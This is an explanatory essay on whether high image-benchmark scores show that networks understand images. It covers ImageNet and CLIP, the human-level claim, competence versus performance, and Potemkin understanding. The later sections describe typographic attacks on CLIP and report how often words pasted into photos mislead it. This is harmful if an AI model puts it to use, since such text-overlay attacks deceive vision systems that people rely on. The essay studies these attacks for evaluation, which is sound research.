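# Do high benchmark scores show that deep networks understand images?

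## What an image benchmark measures and what is inferred from it

Image recognition is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers report what a picture shows. Deep neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings a computer tunes on millions of examples, have led the field since 2012. Researchers rank them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of pictures with agreed answers. On the best-known benchmark, CLIP, a network OpenAI released in 2021, does as well as a classifier trained on the benchmark's own pictures. But when researchers at OpenAI stuck a label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

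### From pixels to an answer

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. An image classifier takes in this grid and returns one answer from a fixed list of classes. Its early layers combine neighbouring pixels into numbers that respond to edges and patches of colour, later layers combine those into numbers that respond to textures and parts, and the last layer produces one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability. During training, the computer compares these probabilities with the label that people gave the picture and adjusts the network's settings slightly to raise the probability of the correct class. A classifier with a thousand classes can return only those thousand answers,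 so it cannot answer "none of these" or "an apple with a piece of paper on it".

CLIP does not use a fixed list of labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs. The computer compared every picture in a batch with every text, measuring how closely their embeddings pointed the same way (the cosine of the angle between them). It then adjusted both networks to raise the cosine for the 32,768 true pairs and lower it for the billion or so false ones.

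To classify a picture with CLIP, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the picture's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP has not been trained on that list of classes. Before the softmax step, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a factor of up to 100, so small differences produce confident answers. With a factor of 100, similarities of 0.28 for "apple" and 0.24 for "iPod" become probabilities of 98% and 2%, and swapping the similarities would make the model equally confident in "iPod".

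CLIP estimates which text is most likely to accompany a picture. That text usually names the main object, but not always. The wording of the candidate text also affects CLIP's score. "Crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine, and the ImageNet benchmark has a class for each. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a" before each class name, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 different phrasings. Their headline result of 76.2% is therefore a score for CLIP together with a set of sentences.

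A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images as input. In the common design, an image network, often one from the CLIP family, cuts the picture into patches and produces an embedding for each. A small connecting network converts these embeddings into the format the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted patches and the question, and generates an answer one word or piece of a word at a time. That answer can draw on the picture, the wording of the question, and what the model learned from text in training. Nothing in the design forces the answer to depend on the picture, and the model will still produce an answer, often a fluent one, if the patches are removed.

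### How the tests are built and scored

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million pictures, sorted under nouns from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. An "ImageNet score" nearly always refers to a smaller set of 1,000 classes, chosen by the organisers of an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how they built this set. They searched for the name of each class on image search engines, in English and in other languages, including Chinese and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then compared each picture with a definition of the class and voted on whether it showed the thing defined. A picture was included once enough votes agreed, and the number needed varied by class, so a picture of a Burmese cat might need five voters while a picture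 of any cat needed fewer. The set has about 1.2 million training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures, and the organisers kept the test labels secret. Most published scores come from the validation pictures. The labels are accurate in the sense that the named thing is almost always in the picture. When the organisers rechecked 1,500 test pictures, they found five labelled wrongly.

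But the workers answered a yes-or-no question, "is there a strawberry here?", and each picture has only one label. A picture of a strawberry next to an apple may count only as a strawberry. The competition therefore allowed five guesses per picture and marked a system right if any guess matched the label. This is top-5 scoring; the stricter top-1 score counts only the first guess. CLIP's 76.2% is its top-1 score, and its top-5 score is 95%.

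Visual question benchmarks pair a picture with a question, such as how many people are on the bench. For VQA, an early and widely used benchmark from 2015, crowd workers wrote the questions and ten people answered each one. A model's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten gave it, and partial marks if one or two did. Many later benchmarks use multiple choice, where random guessing among four options scores 25% on average. In both formats, the scoring program only compares the final answer with a key, so the score doesn't show how the system reached that answer.

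### What the score estimates

A model's score on the 50,000 test pictures is used to estimate its accuracy on the unlimited supply of pictures from which the organisers drew them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) points out that nearly all evaluation in machine learning uses test scores this way. The estimate is very accurate if the test pictures were drawn at random. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n pictures, the score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 90% on 50,000 pictures, that is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50,000), or about 0.13 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy of roughly 89.7% to 90.3%.

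The formula doesn't account for pictures from other sources, and accuracy can fall even when the new source is very similar. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test using Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the original pictures. They took pictures uploaded in a similar period, had Mechanical Turk workers review them under the same instructions, and kept 10,000. PNASNet, the best model they tried and among the strongest of 2018, fell from 82.9% (with an interval of 82.5 to 83.2) on the original test to 72.2% on the new one. Most of the other models lost between 11 and 14 points. The margin of error on a test of 10,000 pictures is only about one point, so chance can't explain these drops.

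The later models, which had been tuned more, lost slightly less accuracy on the new test than the earlier ones, and the ranking hardly changed. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test, the later models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder, although no one had intended them to be. They found that they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate pictures.

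Some of the drop may come from how answers are scored. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that more of the new pictures contain several nameable objects, so models lose marks for giving a correct name that is not the official one. When they let each of 315 models give as many answers as a picture had valid labels, the drop shrank substantially. Scoring probably does not explain all of it, though. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, also collected multiple labels for the pictures in both tests, which should have helped the models, and trained five people to do the task. On the 590 object classes, the humans' lead in accuracy over the best model still grew from 4% on the old test to 10% on the new one.

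The CLIP results also show that two networks with the same ImageNet accuracy can perform very differently on other images. ResNet-101, a classifier from 2015, matches the best CLIP model on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven other collections, which included sketches and video frames. ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes there as on ImageNet, while the CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the other collections by up to 75%. Radford and colleagues then fitted a new final layer to CLIP using ImageNet's training pictures. Its ImageNet accuracy rose 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equate with about three years of progress in the field, but its average accuracy on the seven other collections fell slightly.

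### The human-level claim

According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the competition's winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the deep network AlexNet won, and to 6.7% in 2014 with Google's GoogLeNet. To test how well a person could do, Andrej Karpathy, one of the competition's organisers, built a web page that showed a picture and a list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example photographs for each, and allowed five guesses. Russakovsky and colleagues report that one of two annotators practised on 500 pictures, labelled 1,500 more at about a minute each, and got 5.1% wrong, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. The other practised on 100, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong.

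The 5.1% became "human-level performance". In February 2015 He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper from Microsoft Research, reported an error of 4.94% and announced that they had surpassed it. (The textbook gives the honour to ResNet, which reached 3.57% later that year.)

This was a weak comparison between machines and people. It compared a network with one person, whose error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 pictures has a standard error of almost 0.6 percentage points. The annotator's true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to 6%, while the network's lead was only 0.16 points. The two annotators also tended to make mistakes on different pictures. At least one of them was right on all but 2.4% of the 204 pictures they both labelled, while GoogLeNet got 4.9% wrong.

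Of the first annotator's errors, 37% were confusions between similar species and breeds (the list has more than 100 kinds of dog), and 24% came from not realising that the right class was on the list. GoogLeNet seldom confused breeds, but 21% of its errors involved small or thin objects, which caused none of the annotator's errors. It also had trouble with photographs that had colour filters. Anyone who studied the list for longer would beat the 5.1%, but the improvement would not come from better eyesight. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday things. In the larger comparison by Shankar and colleagues, only the newest models of 2020, five years after the announcement, matched the best of the five people tested.

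Benchmark photographs tend to be clean, typical views, so Goodfellow (*Defense Against the Dark Arts*, 2018) used his phone to photograph an apple inside a mesh bag. A leading vision model at the time gave the picture only one tag, "material". Goodfellow's family weren't certain what it was, but they could tell it was fruit, and apple was their top guess.

Near the top of the scale, the score also starts to measure agreement with the labels' quirks. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation images more carefully and found that recent gains were substantially smaller on the new labels. *When does dough become a bagel?*, a 2022 review of the best models' remaining errors, found that nearly half of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes, while 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. So a score can both understate a network's ability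 and hide obvious errors.

### From the score to understanding

Psychologists say a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is meant to. The written part of a driving test is a good measure of whether people know road signs but a poor measure of whether they can park. Another thousand questions would make the score more precise, but it would still be a poor measure of parking. Similarly, using 50,000 photographs in an image benchmark makes the score more precise but no better as a measure of whether a network understands images.

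A benchmark produces a score whether or not it is valid, so a serious failure of validity can go unnoticed. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave people questions from nine text benchmarks and compared their responses with the official answers. Agreement averaged 69.7%, but on a test of whether a remark is supportive it was 45%, worse than a coin toss. A perfect score on that test would hardly show that a model understands what people find supportive.

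For images, the step from "this network scores 90%" to "this network understands images" rests on three premises, which people seldom spell out:

1. The system reached its right answers by using the image.
2. Its accuracy holds beyond the kind of image in the test.
3. A system that meets both conditions understands images.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks for an image classifier, even though the image is the only input. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best results from the 2012 to 2014 competitions and sorted them by the real-world size of the object. For very large objects, such as mosques, boathouses and steel arch bridges, classification was 96.4% accurate. When systems also had to mark where the object was, accuracy fell to 73.4%, the lowest for any size. The organisers' explanation is that such objects have distinctive surroundings. A network that infers "boathouse" from the lake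 has used the image but may have made little use of the boathouse. The lake is then a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer on the test but is not what the testers wanted to measure. Multimodal models raise a further concern, because the wording of the question may give away the answer.

The contrast between ResNet-101 and CLIP shows that premise 2 is a matter of degree. Its range needs to be specified, because even people cannot make out every blurred photograph.

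Premise 3 differs from the others because no accuracy figure could settle it. In *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine*, the journalist Dana Smith interviews the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks that naming things falls well short of comprehension. As Smith describes the problem, a network can name the breed of a dog in a new photograph without knowing that the person is walking the dog and not the other way round. This was a fair point about image classifiers, but multimodal models can say who is walking whom, so the objection now needs either a harder example or a stricter definition of comprehension.

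Failures have many causes, so a failure does not by itself show that a system lacks the ability its score suggested. People draw that conclusion when a system fails because someone has stuck a label on the apple or altered the pixels in a way no one would notice. The second ImageNet annotator got 12% of the pictures wrong, but nearly half of those errors came from overlooking the right entry in a list of 1,000. Those oversights don't show that the annotator could not see what was in the photographs. The annotator's performance (what they did) fell short of their competence (what they were able to do). Whether something similar is true of CLIP and the apple depends on what the label changed inside the model.

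## Competence and performance

The terms come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of their language and performance as their use of it in concrete situations. Everyday speech is full of false starts and sentences that change structure halfway, but this doesn't mean the speaker doesn't know English. Speech would directly reflect knowledge only in an ideal speaker with no memory limits or lapses of attention.

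One of Chomsky's examples is a sentence that begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". It is grammatical, because English allows one clause inside another, yet most people can't follow it. They easily understand "this is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese", which has just as many clauses. A listener can take in those clauses one at a time, but the nested sentence requires remembering both the man and the boy until their verbs arrive. Chomsky's explanation is that memory is finite, which predicts trouble with nested clauses and none with chained ones. People who can't follow the nested sentence by ear can usually work it out with pencil and paper, so they already knew the grammar.

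Test results can overstate or understate competence. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2025), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the familiar examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but panics and fails. To avoid the question of whether a machine can "know" anything, they define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how close its behaviour comes to that standard. They complain that AI researchers mostly apply the distinction in one direction, looking for the trick behind a high score but accepting a low score as proof that the ability is missing.

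### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, examines the neglected question of what image classifiers' errors show about their competence. He starts with errors no adult would make, such as calling an overturned school bus on a wintry road a snowplow. Many researchers inferred from such errors that networks process images fundamentally differently from humans.

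Firestone argues that a difference in behaviour does not by itself show a difference in ability. Two people can look at the same photograph of a dress and see it as blue and black or as white and gold, and nobody supposes that their brains have radically different designs. He also points out that people and networks work under different constraints. They receive different input, have different answers available to them, and come to the test with different preparation. Any of these could make them behave differently even if their abilities are similar. So a difference in behaviour is good evidence of a difference in ability only after someone has equalised the constraints or allowed for them.

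Psychologists who study infants and animals already separate competence from performance. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have clumsy hands. Researchers therefore showed infants a kind of puppet show that they only had to watch. The infants stared longer at an object that floated without support than at one resting on a surface, suggesting that they do know something about gravity. A similar test with a chimpanzee had the opposite result. A chimpanzee that grows up around English speakers doesn't learn to speak, but that may only be because it has the wrong vocal tract. So a research team had human parents raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

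In vision, some of the differences lie in the input. A network receives the exact numbers in an image file, while a person receives whatever the screen displays and the eye transmits. Some adversarial perturbations, which are changes computed to make a model answer wrongly, are too small to alter anything on an ordinary 8-bit display, so people cannot see them. Firestone also cites an experiment in which perturbations made to fool models even after passing through a simulated human retina swayed people's answers too.

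Other differences between networks and people lie in the output. Many networks answer "golf ball" when shown a teapot with the texture of a golf ball, while people answer "teapot". Two visitors to Michelangelo's *David* might say "man" and "marble" even if their eyesight is similar, especially if each would have given the other's word second. Networks produce a ranked list of answers, and Firestone suggests asking people for one as well. People also agree more often with a network's odd labels for noise-like images when they have to choose from the network's list of labels.

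The choice of test items can also favour either people or networks. Ullman and colleagues tested both on small patches of photographs, which they had chosen by testing people. People recognised the object almost perfectly until the patch shrank past a critical size, when their accuracy fell sharply, whereas the networks' accuracy declined gradually. This seemed to show that people, unlike networks, rely on indivisible features, such as an aeroplane's cockpit and wheel. But when Funke and colleagues chose patches using a network's own responses, its accuracy fell just as sharply, so the results no longer suggested a difference in kind. People and networks still needed different patches, so they probably rely on different features.

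One of Firestone's cases is weaker. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to label a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant, while networks trained on pictures whose textures don't indicate the class label it a cat. Firestone concludes that the first networks could have used shape, although their training didn't require it. But retraining changes a network, whereas the infants at the puppet show were not taught about gravity. The result shows that this type of network can learn to use shape, which is little evidence that the original one already could.

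Firestone also describes a difference between people and networks that unfair testing doesn't explain. In 2018 Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks, the usual design for image classifiers at the time, on puzzles made of simple shapes. The networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but all nine stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one of these same-different problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Human limitations can't explain the gap, because people did better. Nor can a restricted list of answers, since people and networks had the same two options. The task doesn't depend on being human either, because ducklings and pigeons can do similar ones. Firestone concludes that these networks lacked the ability, much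 as Nim lacked grammar. His conclusion covers that generation of networks, not the multimodal models of 2026.

Firestone doesn't expect every experiment to make all these corrections. He asks anyone who claims a deep difference between people and machines to run the fairer test or explain why the constraint doesn't matter, as developmental psychologists already have to do.

### The human yardstick

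Millière and Rathkopf extend the argument to language models. They call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something else may have caused it. In one of their cases, Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

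The amount of computation can also affect a model's answers. Huginn-0125, an experimental language model from 2025, can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. In one test sentence, someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars needs larger jars because something was too big. With the same model and the same question about what was too big, the preferred answer was "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", which is correct, after more.

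A network can even contain a sound method and a bad one at the same time. Small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) can develop a general method and still give wrong answers, because memorised answers interfere with it. Further training removes the memorised answers, and accuracy rises. Similar interference might explain CLIP's mistake with the labelled apple. Test scores alone would seldom reveal such interference, and Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model.

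A task demand counts as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. For example, a researcher can ask a language model which of two sentences is better English, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. Comparing probabilities often gives better results. Judging grammar is a different ability from being sensitive to it, so comparing probabilities is also the fairer way to measure sensitivity.

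They also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the refusal to credit a machine that succeeds by a non-human method. They judge competence by how general the method is. A procedure that adds any two numbers counts as competence in addition, even if people would find it strange, but a giant table of memorised sums doesn't, because it is useless for any sum outside the table. By the same standard, a network that recognises apples by features no person uses may still be competent at the task, provided those features keep working in new settings.

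Comparisons can also overrate humans. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) uses "anthropofabulation" to mean defining an ability by human standards and then exaggerating how well humans meet them. Comparative psychologists have tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, then attributed the difference in scores to species. The well-known human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet also reflects favourable conditions, since it came from the better and more practised of two annotators.

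Buckner applies this to the complaint that networks need vastly more examples than people. People ordinarily count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. But human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes, and the brain replays memories during sleep, so Buckner would count tens of thousands of examples. The right number is much more than one but probably lower than Buckner's, since thousands of glimpses of one toy give less information about toys in general than photographs of thousands of toys.

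### Potemkin understanding

There is an argument for trusting machines' successes less than people's, and it is as serious as the argument so far for giving machines the benefit of the doubt. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams still work on people because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a handful of questions exposes the mistake.

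To define this formally, they start with all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that marks each string x as valid, f(x) = 1, or invalid, f(x) = 0. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any human interpretation that agrees with f\* on all of S agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its f matches f\* on all of S but differs from it somewhere else. (The name refers to Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.) A keystone test is therefore valid for models if they can misunderstand a concept only in ways that people can.

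The distinction between competence and performance applies to image benchmarks. A person who can name the objects in thousands of photographs would not mistake an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod, so a test designed for people would have no reason to include such an apple. A network may pass the same test and still make that mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins in text, using 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model first had to define a concept, and the definition served as the keystone. It then had to use the concept by saying whether something was an example of it, producing an example under set constraints, and editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

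The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the production tasks, 40% of the editing tasks and about 28% of the recognition tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues report the recognition figure as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that 1 would stand for guessing. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

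In a second experiment, the models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether it was an example. They contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average. GPT-4o did so in 32%, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, in fewer than 2%.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They tried longer keystones, which also required correct answers to several questions about examples, and models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions. The post's other main objection, that the study has no human baseline, is harder to answer. The study gives examples of errors that people who understood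 the concept would supposedly not make, but it didn't measure how often people make them on the same tasks. The post also objects to the doubling and halves all three error rates to undo it, although only the rate for recognising examples needed halving. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that language models generalise badly, and guesses that people would make fewer such errors.

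A defender of the models might say that they had the concepts but failed to apply them, perhaps for lack of time to think. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers, and DeepSeek-V3 doesn't. R1 did somewhat better at recognising examples, about the same at producing them, and worse at editing (52% errors against V3's 36%). More thinking evidently didn't remove the errors, although the comparison isn't clean because these are two different models. GPT-4o's failed rhyme is harder to classify. Mancoridis and colleagues see incoherence in such cases, but a system that understood rhyme and was bad at composing to order would behave in the same way.

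### Can a claim of hidden competence be wrong?

If a defender can always blame a failure on some constraint, the claim that a system has competence becomes unfalsifiable. Chomsky's book gives this objection some support, since he saw no reason to expect that reliable practical tests for notions such as grammaticalness would ever appear. Linguists can at least check a proposed test against native speakers' intuitions, but there is no equivalent authority on what a network can do.

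Buckner adds that people can define a competence in different ways, so a disagreement about what matters can look like a disagreement about facts. He is suspicious of critics who demand "real" or "genuine" learning, because they can redefine those words whenever a machine meets the old definition. Defenders can redefine terms too. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?". Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letters, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Whether counting is a side demand or part of the skill depends on how one defines analogy, which another experiment won't settle.

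One option is to do without hidden competence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions. On this definition a single failed item is only an observation, since ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer could have caused it. This is a sensible way to keep records. But once the records separate one condition from another, they show that the anxious student fails in exam halls and passes at home without explaining why. An explanation would also help to predict how the student will do in conditions nobody has tried.

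The better reply to the objection is that experiments have shown claims of hidden competence to be wrong before. If only the vocal tract had kept chimpanzees from language, Nim should have learned to sign in sentences, but he did not. The claim about infants would have been undermined if they had stared at both objects for equally long, and so would Chomsky's appeal to memory if people had found the cat and the rat as confusing as the man and the boy. In each case someone named an obstacle, which committed them to a prediction about what would happen without it. A defender who names no obstacle, or finds a new one after every failure, predicts nothing. Firestone admits that a still more accommodating test might one day reveal grammar in Nim, or a sense of sameness in those nine networks, but that possibility alone is no reason to believe that either exists.

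*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) turns this kind of test into a measurement for multimodal models. The method breaks a task into steps and measures success on a step X under three conditions: with no help, with correct answers to the earlier steps it depends on, and with false ones. The capability is P(X = 1 | do(A = a)), the probability of success when the experimenter sets the help A to the state a. If a model can't say which of two cups is nearer the window, but succeeds once someone tells it where the cups and the window are, then it could already compare distances and had trouble finding the objects.

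Help meant to reveal a model's existing ability has to avoid giving it the answer. Telling the model which cup is nearer would raise its score even if it couldn't work that out from the image. Training it on thousands of pictures of cups and windows might create the ability instead of revealing it.

Anyone who credits a system with an ability it failed to show must say in advance which constraint hid the ability and what change of conditions would lift that constraint. The change must not alter the system itself, and it must not supply the answer or any part of the ability. If the same system then succeeds on fresh examples, it had the competence, at least for examples of that kind. If it fails, or if nobody can name such a change, the original failure counts against it. Sceptics about a high score must likewise name the shortcut they suspect, remove it, and check whether the score holds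 up.

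## How words in a picture change a model's answer

Written words are a convenient shortcut to study because a researcher can add, change or cover a word in a picture and leave everything else alone. CLIP was not designed to read, but its training pictures are full of signs, logos and product names, and the accompanying text often repeats those words. A network that can read them will therefore match more pictures with their texts. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked inside the model to see how words affected it.

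### Units that respond to a thing and to its name

In 2005 neuroscientists described a cell in the human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name. Goh and colleagues found similar units in CLIP. A unit is one of the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, and it is high for some pictures and low for others. To learn what a unit responds to, they searched a large collection for the pictures that gave it the highest values. They also used a computer to adjust an image's pixels to make the unit's value as high as possible.

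Unit 244 in the second-to-last layer of one mid-sized CLIP model responds strongly to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of the character, and to a picture of the word "spider". Another unit responds to yellow things and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Older classifiers seem to lack such units. A unit for people in GoogLeNet, the 2014 competition winner, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

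CLIP's answer depends on weighted sums of units like these, and a few units can have a large effect on it. Goh and colleagues built a classifier that used an average of only three units per ImageNet class, and the right class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of pictures. A word that activates the right unit therefore has a good chance of changing the answer. One unit responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and OpenAI used dollar signs to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Placing misleading text in an image so that a model answers according to the text is called a typographic attack.

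To measure how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues printed a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, which changed 7 to 8% of the pixels. Without the text, CLIP classified 74.2% of the pictures correctly. Adding "trash" made it label 95.4% of the pictures as waste containers, and adding "shark" made it label 62.2% as great white sharks. "Meow" produced the label "Siamese cat" for 46.5% of the pictures, and "$$$" produced "piggy bank" for 36.4%. No class is named "meow", so CLIP had linked the word to cats and was not just matching its spelling to a class name.

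These success rates are close to a best case for the attacker. Goh and colleagues looked for units that were sensitive to text and searched the class names for short ones that worked well. A random word would probably succeed less often. But the attack needs no computing or access to the model, and it works with pen and paper, as the apple labelled "iPod" showed. Gizmodo reported that CLIP gave its wrong answer a higher confidence score than it had given the right one.

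### The arithmetic of a label

Such confidence is less surprising once one works through the calculation. Suppose there are only two classes, "Granny Smith" and "iPod", and call the picture's similarities to their sentences a and b. After CLIP multiplies both by 100 and applies the softmax function, the probability of "Granny Smith" is

1 / (1 + e^(100(b − a))).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bare apple has a similarity of 0.27 to "Granny Smith" and 0.22 to "iPod". Multiplying by 100 gives 27 and 22, a difference of 5. Since e^5 is about 148, the odds are about 148 to 1 in favour of "Granny Smith", a probability of 99.3%.

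When someone sticks on the label, the embedding of the whole picture shifts towards texts about iPods. Its similarity to "iPod" rises to 0.31, and its similarity to "Granny Smith" falls to 0.25. After scaling, the difference is 6 in favor of "iPod". Since e^6 is about 403, the probability of "Granny Smith" drops to about 0.2%.

In this example, the similarity to "Granny Smith" fell by only 0.02, while the label's probability fell by 99 percentage points. Each increase of 0.01 in the gap between two similarities multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A probability of 0.2% therefore means that another sentence matched the picture better, but it doesn't show how much information about the apple remains in the embedding.

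CLIP's similarities are also close together in practice. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) recorded them as a simulated robot searched a house for a named object. The right object scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker with the object's name on it could score in the same range as the object itself, so a piece of paper that says "cup" can match the text "cup" as well as a real cup does.

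### Words against colours

Words can also mislead people. In the Stroop task, a standard psychological test of this effect, people see the word "red" printed in green and have to name the colour of the ink. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts that in the original experiment, naming 100 such colours took 110.3 seconds, against 63.3 seconds for 100 plain squares. Children who cannot yet read show little of this interference. Adults mostly slow down and make a few more errors. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a similar task and found a very high error rate, and they point out that CLIP cannot take longer over a hard picture.

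Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller version of this test in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*. They wrote ten colour words in ten colours, which gave 90 pictures where the word named a different colour from its ink. CLIP had to pick one of ten sentences about what the text said and, separately, one of ten about the colour of the ink. It picked the right word for 97.8% of the pictures and the right ink for about 20%, where guessing would give 10%. SigLIP-2, a 2025 model of the same family, got every word right but only 5 to 6% of the inks.

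CLIP can tell the colours apart. When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters into nonsense, about 78% of its answers matched the ink. The colour words were interfering, and measurements suggest this is because words affect CLIP's embeddings more than colours do. Adding different words to pictures of plain colours pushed the embeddings much further apart than adding different colours to pictures of words. When Teker and colleagues directly moved the embeddings in a direction associated with a word, CLIP's choice reliably changed. Moving them in a direction associated with a colour had much less effect.

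Qwen2-VL-7B, a multimodal model from 2024, did better, but its score depended heavily on how the question was worded. A single figure for how easily it is misled would therefore mean little without the exact wording. The model was right on 60.0% of the mismatched pictures when asked just for the ink colour, but on only 31.1% when told to ignore the written word, possibly because the instruction drew attention to the word. Across nine other phrasings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

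### Labels that raise a score

A word can also push a model towards the right answer. Fort, in *Pixels still beat text* (2021), tested CLIP on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes such as bird, frog and truck. CLIP got 87.37% of the 10,000 test pictures right without any training on them. Fort then wrote the class names by hand, scanned them and pasted the correct one onto each picture. Accuracy rose to 100%, without a single mistake. (Stickers with the wrong name typically changed the answer to that name, although Fort could override any sticker with tiny changes to the pixels.)

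After Fort added the stickers, CLIP no longer had to recognise the objects in the 1,263 pictures it had got wrong, because it could read their names instead. If a tenth of the pictures in a test included the name of the object shown, and the model did as well on the rest as it did on CIFAR-10, its score would be 88.6% instead of 87.4%. The gain is small, but differences of about one point often decide which model leads a benchmark. Product photographs, shop fronts and book covers frequently include such names. A test that contains them measures a mixture of recognising and reading, and the overall score doesn't show how much of each.

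Whether reading words in a picture inflates a model's score depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Reading "pharmacy" over a door is a good way to find a pharmacy, and it is a shortcut only if someone cites the score as evidence that the model can recognise a pharmacy by its shelves.

### Measuring the effect on photographs

The largest set of real photographs for studying such attacks comes from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025). Nine people with nine different phones photographed objects in homes, shops and streets. They placed a sticky note next to each object with an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The set contains 1,162 photographs, with 660 different objects and 206 words.

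Each photograph has three versions. The first has the handwritten note. In the second, Westerhoff and colleagues painted over the writing in the note's own colour, leaving the note blank. In the third, they put the word back in a computer font. The object, lighting and paper are the same in the blank and handwritten versions, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from the writing.

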